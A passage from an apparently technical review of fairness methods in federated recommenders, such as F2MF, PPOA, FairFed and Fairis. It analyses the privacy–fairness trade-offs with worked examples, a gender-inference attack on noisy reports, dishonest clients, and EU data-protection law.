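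The strongest setting, $\lambda = 0.9$, did surprisingly little to close the gender gap. Phones in the better-served group multiply their updates by 0.1, and the others multiply theirs by 1.9. If men are better served, as they were in Ding and colleagues' test on MovieLens 1M, women's share of the influence would rise from 28% to 88%. That should be more than enough to close a gap caused by weights alone, so most of the remaining gap probably has another cause, such as women's ratings being harder to predict from the data.

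The scaling may also be weaker than it looks. After applying the factor, each F2PGNN phone protects privacy by shrinking any update that exceeds a set size before uploading it. A factor of 1.9 therefore has no effect on an update that was already at the limit.

### Separate averages for each group

Ding and colleagues argue that men and women should have separate averages. Their method, PPOA, gives each gender its own item embeddings, averaged only over its members. PPOA produces the same result as computing two averages with everyone's gender known, but it uses a single sum and the server doesn't learn who belongs to which group.

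It does this by giving each gender a pair of numbers, $(p, q)$ for one and $(-q, p)$ for the other. These pairs are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. Each phone replaces every number $x$ in its item embeddings with $x$ times the pair for its owner's gender.

Suppose men have the pair (2, 1) and women have (−1, 2). Two men have 0.3 and 0.5 for some entry in a film's embedding, and one woman has 0.9. The phones upload:

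| User | Entry | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Second man | 0.5 | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Woman | 0.9 | (−0.9, 1.8) |
| Sum | | (0.7, 2.6) |

The server sends the sum, (0.7, 2.6), to every phone. A man's phone takes its dot product with his pair, (2, 1), which gives 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 2.6 = 4.0. Dividing by $p^2 + q^2 = 5$ gives 0.8, the total for the two men. The woman's phone computes −1 × 0.7 + 2 × 2.6 = 4.5, and dividing by 5 gives her value, 0.9. The phones also upload their pairs, which add up to (3, 4). The same calculation on that sum gives the counts, two men and one woman, so the men's phones divide 0.8 by 2. Random masks that cancel out in the sum hide the individual uploads.

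Each phone uploads twice as many numbers as usual, so Ding and colleagues round each number from 32 bits to 16 to keep the upload the same size, with a negligible effect on accuracy. More groups would need longer codes. Five age groups, for example, would need five numbers for every original one, so each upload would be 2.5 times the normal size even with rounding.

Ding and colleagues compared PPOA with plain federated matrix factorisation and with F2MF, using $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$ for the latter. These are the gaps between men and women:

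| Dataset | Measure | No correction | F2MF | PPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Hit rate at 10 | 0.0128 | 0.0078 | 0.0316 |
| MovieLens 100K | NDCG at 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.0051 |
| MovieLens 1M | Hit rate at 10 | 0.0429 | 0.0264 | 0.0165 |
| MovieLens 1M | NDCG at 10 | 0.0234 | 0.0177 | 0.0110 |
| Foursquare, New York | Hit rate at 10 | 0.0564 | 0.0207 | 0.0038 |
| Foursquare, New York | NDCG at 10 | 0.0209 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |

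PPOA had the smallest gap on two datasets and the largest on MovieLens 100K. But on MovieLens 100K, both genders did better with PPOA than with any other method. Women's NDCG rose from 0.2072 without correction to 0.2243, and men's from 0.2061 to 0.2192. Someone who looked only at the gap would reject PPOA there, even though it improved results for both genders. The gaps on the two small datasets could be due to chance, so the MovieLens 1M result is the most informative of the three.

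Ding and colleagues tested whether the men's and women's film embeddings capture different tastes by swapping the two sets before the final evaluation. NDCG on MovieLens 100K fell by 28.62%. They take this as confirmation that each set had captured its own group's preferences.

The swap doesn't quite show that, because the meaning of each position in an embedding is arbitrary. If Chloe's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) and a film's is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.74. A second model could store the same numbers in the opposite order, with Chloe at (0.2, 0.9) and the film at (0.1, 0.8), and give the same score. Combining Chloe's embedding from the first model with the film's from the second gives 0.25, although the models agree completely. Two averages trained separately for long enough can drift in this way, so part of the 28.62% could come from a mismatch between models rather than a difference in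 taste. Retraining each person's user embedding on the other group's film embeddings would be a better test. Another would be to split users at random into two groups of the same sizes and see how much of PPOA's gain remains.

Separate averages leave a small group with less data. Women in MovieLens 1M would lose the help of 72% of users, many of whom like the same films. Ding and colleagues expect that models for small groups may be underfitted, meaning that they have too little data to learn from. They suggest, but don't test, mixing the two averages:

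$$\Theta_g \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\Theta_g + \gamma\,\Theta_h$$

where $h$ is the other group and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

A single $\gamma$ is unlikely to suit both groups. Suppose a round in the one-number model has 95 phones from group A and five from group B, and each upload has a random error with variance 4. The loss for B's members is lowest at $\gamma = 0.43$, where it falls from 0.80 to 0.45. The loss for A's members is lowest at $\gamma = 0.02$, and at 0.43 it would rise from 0.04 to 0.35. The mix should therefore depend on group size.

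### Does closing the gap hold the better-served group back?

Ding and colleagues object to F2MF mainly because it narrows the gap partly by slowing down the better-served group. They call this unfair to that group, which often contributes most of the data, and point out that it conflicts with Pareto optimality, where no one can be helped without harming someone else. In their tests, F2MF held back men on both MovieLens datasets.

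There are two versions of this objection. One is that a gap penalty rewards levelling down. For F2MF, this depends on $\lambda$. With $\rho = 1$ and men better served, the method in effect minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{men}} L_u + (1+\lambda)\sum_{\text{women}} L_u$$

As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, both terms have positive weight, so making men's recommendations worse without improving women's always makes the total worse. Above 1, the men's term turns negative, and the phones would train to make men's recommendations worse. Liu and colleagues stopped at 0.9. The men's losses in Ding and colleagues' tests therefore don't come from an objective that rewards harming men. They more likely come from slower training or from a compromise in the shared embeddings.

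Any choice of weights in a shared model is a compromise, which answers the other version of the objection, that men should not have to accept one at all. In the one-number model, every value between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal, including the 0.3 that results from equal weights, which holds group B back for the benefit of group A. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point, and critics of F2MF are comparing its compromise with another that happens to favour the larger group.

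Even so, moving to equal shares per group raises the average loss over users, and operators will disagree about whether that is worth it. Separate averages avoid most of this trade-off if both groups have enough data, and longer embeddings can avoid it too. It makes sense to try these before accepting a higher loss for either group.

Minimax training never rewards levelling down, because it gains nothing by making the better-served group worse off.

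### Weighting companies by their measured bias

In federated learning more generally, a client is often a hospital, bank or other organisation with many people's data. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues count 48 works on group fairness up to March 2025 and stress that each client may hold data from several groups. Such a client can measure its own bias, for example by comparing how well a model works for its male and female customers. A phone with one owner cannot make this comparison, so these methods mainly suit recommenders whose clients are platforms.

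Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, in *FairFed*, let each client reduce bias in its own training however it likes, then adjust the weights on the server. They measure bias as the difference between two groups' true positive rates. For a job recommender, that rate is the share of suitable jobs that the system recommends. If $F$ is the bias over all clients' data and $F_k$ the bias on client $k$'s data, the weight changes each round by

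$$\bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\right), \qquad \Delta_k = |F - F_k|$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\beta$ sets the strength. The server then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Clients whose bias is close to the overall figure gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose three job platforms start with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The overall bias against women is 0.10, and the bias on each platform is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. With $\beta = 1$, the weights after one round are 0.53, 0.38 and 0.08. The second platform gains more weight than the first, although it is more biased, because its bias equals the overall bias. If the bias values stay the same, another round would make the third platform's weight negative, and the usual implementation sets it to zero.

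If a client has data from only one group, its bias is undefined, so FairFed compares accuracy instead. If each client were a phone with one owner, this would happen for every client. FairFed would then reduce the weight of any client whose accuracy is unusually far from the average, including those of the people who get the worst recommendations.

When FairFed was tested on predicting income from census records, with men and women spread very unevenly across clients, ordinary averaging gave women a true positive rate 17.4 points below men's. FairFed reduced the gap to 1.7 points, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. In predicting reoffending, the best result was a reduction from 6.5 points to 3.7. Ezzeldin and colleagues report these improvements as 93% and 50%, but the figures in their table give 90% and 43%. When the groups were spread evenly, FairFed mostly added little to what clients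 could do alone.

A more natural split, with each US state and Puerto Rico as a client, gave a smaller improvement, from 6.2 points to 5.0. Among hospital nurses, FairFed almost eliminated a 19.9-point gender difference in predicting stress. But its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with about 53% for always guessing the more common answer, and a model that predicts so poorly can easily show little difference between genders.

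Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, object that FairFed rewards clients for matching the overall bias even when that bias is high. Their rule uses each client's own bias, as an absolute value between 0 and 1:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

In their example, three clients have biases of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, and $\eta$ is 1.01. Subtracting each bias from $\eta$ gives 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.78, gives weights of 0.090, 0.444 and 0.466. A larger $\eta$ makes the weights more equal. At 1.32, they would be 0.173, 0.406 and 0.421. Because $\eta$ is above 1, no client's weight reaches zero.

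The rule guarantees that a more biased client has less influence, but the combined model need not be fairer. The table shows the average difference in true positive rates with ten clients, using 1.01 for $\eta$ and 1 for FairFed's $\beta$:

| Data | Data-size weights | Equal weights | FairFed | Fairis | Fairis times data size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.144 |
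| Taiwanese credit | 0.426 | 0.445 | 0.382 | 0.467 | 0.449 |
| Census income | 0.209 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.251 | 0.202 |

No rule was best everywhere, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.11 to 0.29, so most of these differences could be due to chance. On the German data, Fairis gave exactly the same result as equal weights because every client had fitted its small dataset so well that it measured no bias. Chloe's phone would have the same problem with its training loss.

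Trivedi and colleagues designed Fairis mainly to stop a client from making the shared model biased on purpose while keeping it accurate. On the Taiwanese data, one of three clients did this while losing less than one percentage point of its accuracy, and Fairis cut its weight from 33% to 20%. On the census data, a similar attacker kept a weight of 33.5%, because the honest clients were about as biased as the attacker. Fairis also relies on clients to report their bias honestly.

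FairFed has a different weakness, since an attacker can keep its weight by matching the overall bias. When Trivedi and colleagues tried this on the German data, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%. The honest clients had almost no bias, so the attacker had to give up most of the attack to match them.

The overall bias can be large even when every client reports its own bias accurately. Suppose one job platform has 99 women and one man and recommends every suitable job to all of them, while another has one woman and 99 men and never recommends a suitable job to anyone. Each platform treats men and women identically and reports a bias of zero, but across both, women see 99% of their suitable jobs and men see 1%. Fairis would give the two platforms equal weight. FairFed can detect the problem because its server computes the overall bias from counts that the clients supply, but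 both platforms are equally far from that figure, so the weights would not change.

Weights based on bias can also work against the people they are meant to help. Methods like q-FFL give more weight to clients whom the model serves badly, whereas Fairis gives less weight to a platform where women are served badly. This is sensible if the platform is the cause. But if the shared model serves women badly because they have too little influence over it, and most of the women are on that platform, Fairis reduces their influence further.

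## Can the weights be corrected when group membership is private?

Most corrections for a gap between groups depend on knowing each user's group, which a federated recommender should leave on the user's phone. F2MF slows down updates from the better-served group and speeds up the others, so the system needs the average recommendation quality for men and for women. Liu and colleagues, who introduced F2MF, add that people often hide their group because they fear unfair treatment. The people a correction should help may therefore be the least willing to disclose their group.

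The server needs only group totals to correct the weights, which reduces the conflict with privacy. For example, it can compute women's average score from the sum of their scores and the number of women, without knowing who any of them are. The hard part is computing these totals without exposing what each phone contributes.

### Hiding each answer in noise

In F2MF, each phone sends four extra numbers. Two of them report membership, with a 1 for the owner's gender and a 0 for the other. The remaining two report the owner's quality score in the same way, so a man with a score of 0.6 sends 0.6 under men and 0 under women. The phone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, and the server estimates the men's average as

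$$A = \frac{\sum_u (a_u s_u + \text{noise})}{\sum_u (a_u + \text{noise})}$$

where $a_u$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $s_u$ is the user's score. Over enough phones, the noise mostly cancels.

Each phone draws this noise once and keeps it, because the server could average away noise that changed every round. But with only fixed noise, a man's number under men would change as his score changed during training, while his number under women stayed the same, so the server could infer his group. The phones therefore add a second layer of noise to both numbers and redraw it every round.

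Liu and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound on $\sigma$. With enough noise, anyone who guesses a user's gender by picking the larger number should be right with a probability of at most $0.5 + \delta_1$. With little enough noise, the chance that it shifts an average by more than a fraction $H$ should be at most $\delta_2$. For the membership numbers, this gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.5+\delta_1)} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; H\,|\bar X|\,\sqrt{N\delta_2}$$

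where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, $\bar X$ is the true average and $N$ is the number of phones that report. Ding and colleagues take $\delta_1 = 0.1$ and $H = \delta_2 = 0.01$ from the F2MF paper and set $\bar X$ to 1. On MovieLens 1M, the upper bound is then just under 0.08, which they put at 0.07. The lower bound is 2.79.

So no amount of noise satisfies both bounds on that dataset. The bounds are compatible only once about 7.8 million phones report. Liu and colleagues warn operators to check for this, and in their experiments they treat each MovieLens user as 10,000 people. Noise of 1.0 per imagined person then amounts to 0.01 per real user, and F2MF performs almost the same as it does without noise. That result applies to a service where some 60 million phones report, whereas Google's federated system picks a few hundred phones per round.

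### Reading gender through the noise

At $\sigma = 0.07$, a man's membership numbers are close to 1 and 0, and a woman's are close to 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues built an attack that marks a user as exposed if either number is more than three standard deviations from 0 or from 1, which it treats as too far for the noise to explain. On MovieLens 1M, the attack exposed all 6,022 users and identified the gender of 6,016 (99.90%) correctly. This result understates the leak, because a server that picked the larger of the two numbers would almost never be wrong. The difference between them is ten standard deviations from zero.

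The table shows the effect of adding more noise. The two middle columns are Ding and colleagues' results. The last two follow from the formulas above, assuming all 6,040 users report and scores average about 0.5.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Users exposed | Correct among those exposed | Correct when picking the larger number | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100% | 99.90% | About 100% | 0.005 |
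| 0.2 | 99.97% | 99.83% | 99.98% | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 7.87% | 96.62% | 81% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 4.75% | 94.41% | 76% | 0.07 |
| 2.79 | Not tested | Not tested | 60% | 0.20 |

At $\sigma = 1.0$, the attack exposes fewer than 5% of users, but this figure understates the privacy risk because it includes only near-certain cases. Guessing each user's gender by picking the larger number would still be right for 76% of men and 76% of women.

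By then the standard error of 0.07 also exceeds the gender gap in hit rate, which Ding and colleagues measured as 0.043 on this dataset. In any one round, the wrong group has a 28% chance of appearing better served, and F2MF would then slow down the group that is already behind. More than half of the variance comes from noise that phones fix at the start, so an estimate that is wrong about which group is better served will tend to stay wrong.

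Liu and colleagues also describe a version without noise for cases where only a few people refuse to share their group. It leaves those people out and collects exact answers from the rest, assuming that refusal is unrelated to group or quality. That assumption seems optimistic given their own explanation of why people refuse.

### Showing the server only the total

Secure aggregation, which lets the server read only the sum of the phones' masked uploads, avoids most of this trade-off. The four F2MF totals are plain sums, so secure aggregation would work for them directly. The phones could still add noise, but each would need to add only a small share of it. If the shares add up to noise of 2.79 in each total, the error in the estimated gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.002. Even someone who knew every other user's gender could guess the last user's correctly from one set of totals only 60% of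 the time.

*Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), from Apple, uses this combination. Secure aggregation can only add, so the method rewrites the whole fairness correction as sums over users. The server keeps a penalty for each group and raises it while that group's average differs from the overall average by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance matters because, for some fairness measures, exact equality is incompatible with having both differential privacy and useful accuracy.

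PPOA, Ding and colleagues' method with separate averages for men and women, masks the item embeddings as well as the gender codes. Otherwise, the server could see which films each user's update changed and could often guess the user's gender from them. The extra computation took each phone less than a second. A trusted third party hands out the masks. It never sees anyone's gender or updates, but if it passed the masks to the server, the server could read every upload.

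The server still learns each group's average, because the gender codes are public. If only one member of a group takes part in a round, that average is the person's own item embeddings. With 100 phones per round and a group that makes up 1% of users, this happens in 37% of rounds. An operator could discard a group's update when too few of its members take part, but that would slow learning for the groups that separate averages should help.

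*Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by El Bacha and colleagues, presents SaFer-FL, which needs group totals only once, before training. Each phone counts the films its owner liked and disliked, records the counts under the owner's gender, and sends them masked. From the totals, the server computes a weight for every combination of gender and label (liked or disliked), with larger weights for rarer combinations. It sends the weights back, and each phone uses them in its own training. A trusted dealer creates the keys, and the design assumes that every client is honest. An earlier method, PrivFairFL-Pre, splits the counts among several outside servers, so users have to trust that those servers won't pool their pieces.

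When each client is one person's phone, the SaFer-FL weights don't change the influence of women's phones relative to men's. Each phone divides its weighted loss by the sum of its own weights, and all of a woman's ratings carry the women's weights, so any extra weight that women get as a group cancels. The weights only adjust the balance between liked and disliked films within each gender. If the clients were companies with customers of both genders, the weights would shift influence between the groups.

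El Bacha and colleagues tested the method on 75 MovieLens 1M users, about a third of them women, with a model that predicts whether a user will rate a film above 3. The gap is the average difference between men and women in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 62.39% | 0.141 |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | 58.52% | 0.051 |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 61.97% | 0.014 |
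| SaFer-FL, privacy budget 10 | 61.18% | 0.032 |
| SaFer-FL, privacy budget 5 | 59.84% | 0.038 |
| SaFer-FL, privacy budget 1 | 58.84% | 0.042 |

About 58% of the ratings were above 3, so a model that always predicted "liked" would reach about 58% accuracy and have no gap. The rows with accuracy below 59% are close to that baseline, so their small gaps don't mean much. The result without noise is more convincing, though the test included only 75 users.

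### Fairness data on the server

Kaur and colleagues' RS-FairFRS does not require the people who train the model to disclose their gender or age. The server holds seed data, which are ratings from other users whose gender or age is known. Each round, it averages the phones' updates and then trains the result on the seed data, with a penalty on the difference in rating error between the groups. It sends the phones both the ordinary item embeddings and the fairer ones this training produces. When the phones train on their owners' ratings, a second penalty keeps their embeddings close to the fairer ones, because local training could otherwise undo the correction.

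On the two MovieLens datasets, the method cut the gap by about 40% and lowered the rating error. Seed data equal to 20% of the training data worked better than 100%, which Kaur and colleagues attribute to outliers in the larger set. The method still helped when the server had only a quarter of each seed user's ratings.

Only the seed users give up their privacy, and they have to trust the server completely. The method also assumes that they resemble everyone else. In the experiments, they came from the same dataset as the other users, but in practice they would be people who agreed to share their gender and viewing history. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a company could use older public data such as the Netflix challenge, but that dataset lacks the demographic information needed for group labels. Even 20% is a lot to ask, since a service with a million users would need full records on about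 200,000 people.

### Correcting without the attribute

Some methods never use group membership. For example, q-FFL weights users by their loss. Trivedi and colleagues describe another, SFFL, which uses the distance between clients' updates in place of the sensitive statistics. SFFL was designed for census data, where each client holds many people's records.

These methods require the least trust, but the operator can't tell whether the group gap has narrowed without group totals. Loss-based weights with an occasional securely aggregated check would be a reasonable combination, since the check uses the attribute only to measure the gap, not to train the model.

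### Privacy protection can widen the gap

To provide differential privacy, the system usually shrinks any update larger than a limit, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Both steps can do more harm to users the system serves poorly.

In the one-number model with equal weights, the shared number settles at 0.3, where the slope of the loss is 0.6 for the majority, who want dubbed films, and 1.4 for the minority, who want subtitled ones. Limiting each update to 0.6 leaves the majority's updates unchanged but shrinks the minority's by more than half. The shared number then falls to 0.13, which raises the minority's loss from 0.49 to 0.76 and lowers the majority's from 0.09 to 0.02, before the system adds any noise. The noise harms the minority further, because it is the same size for everyone while a small group's combined signal is weaker.

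The clearest evidence from recommenders comes from Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering*. They trained recommenders on two sets of Amazon reviews and two sets of click logs from the shopping site Etsy, with and without differential privacy, and compared the most active 20% of users with the rest. These are the NDCG scores, in percent, for matrix factorisation with a strict privacy budget of 1:

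| Dataset | Active users, without and with privacy | Other users, without and with privacy | Gap, without and with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy home goods | 15.17, 14.44 | 10.73, 9.15 | 4.44, 5.29 |
| Etsy craft supplies | 16.51, 15.75 | 11.72, 10.00 | 4.79, 5.75 |
| Amazon groceries | 14.24, 13.57 | 9.80, 8.12 | 4.45, 5.45 |
| Amazon beauty | 13.66, 13.16 | 9.63, 8.22 | 4.02, 4.94 |

Recommendation quality fell by 4% to 5% for active users and by 15% to 17% for the others. The paper reports that the gap widened by 15% to 20%, but the figures in its results range from 8% to 27% across both of its models.

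The users who lost most had little data, but they were 80% of all users, not a minority. The model was also trained centrally, and the privacy guarantee covered one interaction at a time. Federated systems often protect everything a person contributes, which takes more noise, so the effect on phones could be larger. The same paper reduces the gap by reordering each user's top 20 items under a limit on the difference between groups. On the home goods data, the gap fell to 3.68, below its level without privacy protection. But one computer calculated the reordering for all users together, which a federated system would have to avoid.

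Later results point the same way, though none comes from a large recommender. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found that private federated training worsened unfairness on census records and on a deliberately unfair set of handwritten characters. In El Bacha and colleagues' test, any amount of noise at least doubled the gap that remained after their correction, but the gap stayed well below its size under ordinary averaging. Their second measure, the gap in true positive rates alone, was larger with little noise than with a lot, which suggests that chance strongly affects the results with so few users.

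### Clients that lie

Secure aggregation also hides false reports. Suppose the server sees only the sum of the women's scores in MovieLens 1M, and one phone enters −1,000 instead of a number between 0 and 1. The average for the 1,709 women falls by nearly 0.6, and the server can't tell which phone caused it. A phone can also report the wrong group, which is less obvious. Under F2MF with Ding and colleagues' settings, a man whose phone reports that he is a woman multiplies his update by 1.5 instead of 0.5, which triples his influence. Few individuals would bother to do this, but a film studio with thousands of fake accounts might.

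Companies have stronger reasons to lie when a better fairness score earns them more weight. Fairis gives clients with higher bias scores less weight, so it depends on honest scores. In the earlier example with three clients, the most biased one could raise its weight from 9% to 38%, more than either of the others, by reporting a bias of zero. Trivedi and colleagues call this reliance on honest reporting the sharpest limitation of their method. Their machine-checked proofs of its guarantees assume honest scores. Signing the reports wouldn't help, since a signature proves who sent a score, not that the score is right. They suggest cryptographic proofs that a client computed its score correctly, or spot checks, but have built neither. Fairis also sends the scores unencrypted, so the server learns which clients are more biased.

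Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OursFed*, try to give clients an incentive to report their fairness honestly. They first show that if the server rewards clients according to the fairness they report, every client does best by claiming to be in the fairest class, whatever the others do. They instead propose a menu of contracts, each with a required amount of data and a reward. A client with fairness $f$ and a cost $c$ per data point gains $f r - c z$ from a contract that offers reward $r$ for $z$ data points.

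Suppose the menu offers 10 for 100 data points or 6 for 50, and each point costs a platform 0.07. The server multiplies the payment by the platform's true fairness. A platform with a fairness of 0.9 earns 2.0 from the large contract and 1.9 from the small one, so it picks the large one. A platform with a fairness of 0.6 would lose 1.0 on the large contract and gain 0.1 on the small one, so it picks the small one. Their choices reveal their fairness, but only because the payment depends on it. With flat payments, both would pick the large contract. The server therefore needs some way to observe fairness, at least by the time it pays, even though the reports were supposed to provide that information.

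On classification tasks with two real datasets, *OursFed* improved group fairness by 28.61% over earlier methods and lost at most 2.7% in accuracy. The method suits companies rather than phone owners, who aren't paid per data point.

The server can also check updates against its own data. *GuardFed* (2025) addresses clients that falsify sensitive attributes, corrupt the model, or both. The server collects a small clean dataset, enlarges it with generated examples and trains a fair reference model on it. It then judges each client's update by its distance from the reference and by its group fairness. But an honest client with unusual tastes may also be far from the reference. Rance and Svoboda, in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, found that training methods that resist attacks on private data often produce unfair models, even with fairness methods added. A defence that penalizes unusual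 updates will tend to penalize minorities, and this is harder to notice when group membership is hidden.

### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not special categories, so Article 9 does not prevent an operator from using gender data to close a gender gap, though the operator still needs an ordinary legal basis and must not collect more data than it needs. Article 9 matters more for inferred features. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation also count as special, and a viewing history might do that.

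The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. The EU widened it in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The legal basis is now a new Article 4a. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of personal data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. The Commission had proposed loosening the strict-necessity test, but negotiators restored it (Digital Watch, *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*).

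Most recommenders are not high-risk. The Act's 2024 list covers recruitment, including systems that target job adverts, so a job recommender may qualify, but it doesn't cover recommending films, music or products. The widened exception may still apply to those recommenders. According to the European Parliament's summary of the legislation, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it extends to providers and deployers of "other AI systems and models", again only exceptionally and as far as necessary. The exception permits such processing but doesn't require it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026.

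For a federated recommender, the necessity test probably favours secure aggregation. If phones can add up scores by ethnic group without anyone seeing an individual's answer, an operator will struggle to argue that it has to store each user's ethnicity on a server. The operator would still need a legal basis for the calculation on the phones, because it decides what they compute. Seed data of the kind RS-FairFRS uses would be the hardest to justify for ethnicity or religion, although the ordinary rules would apply to gender and age.
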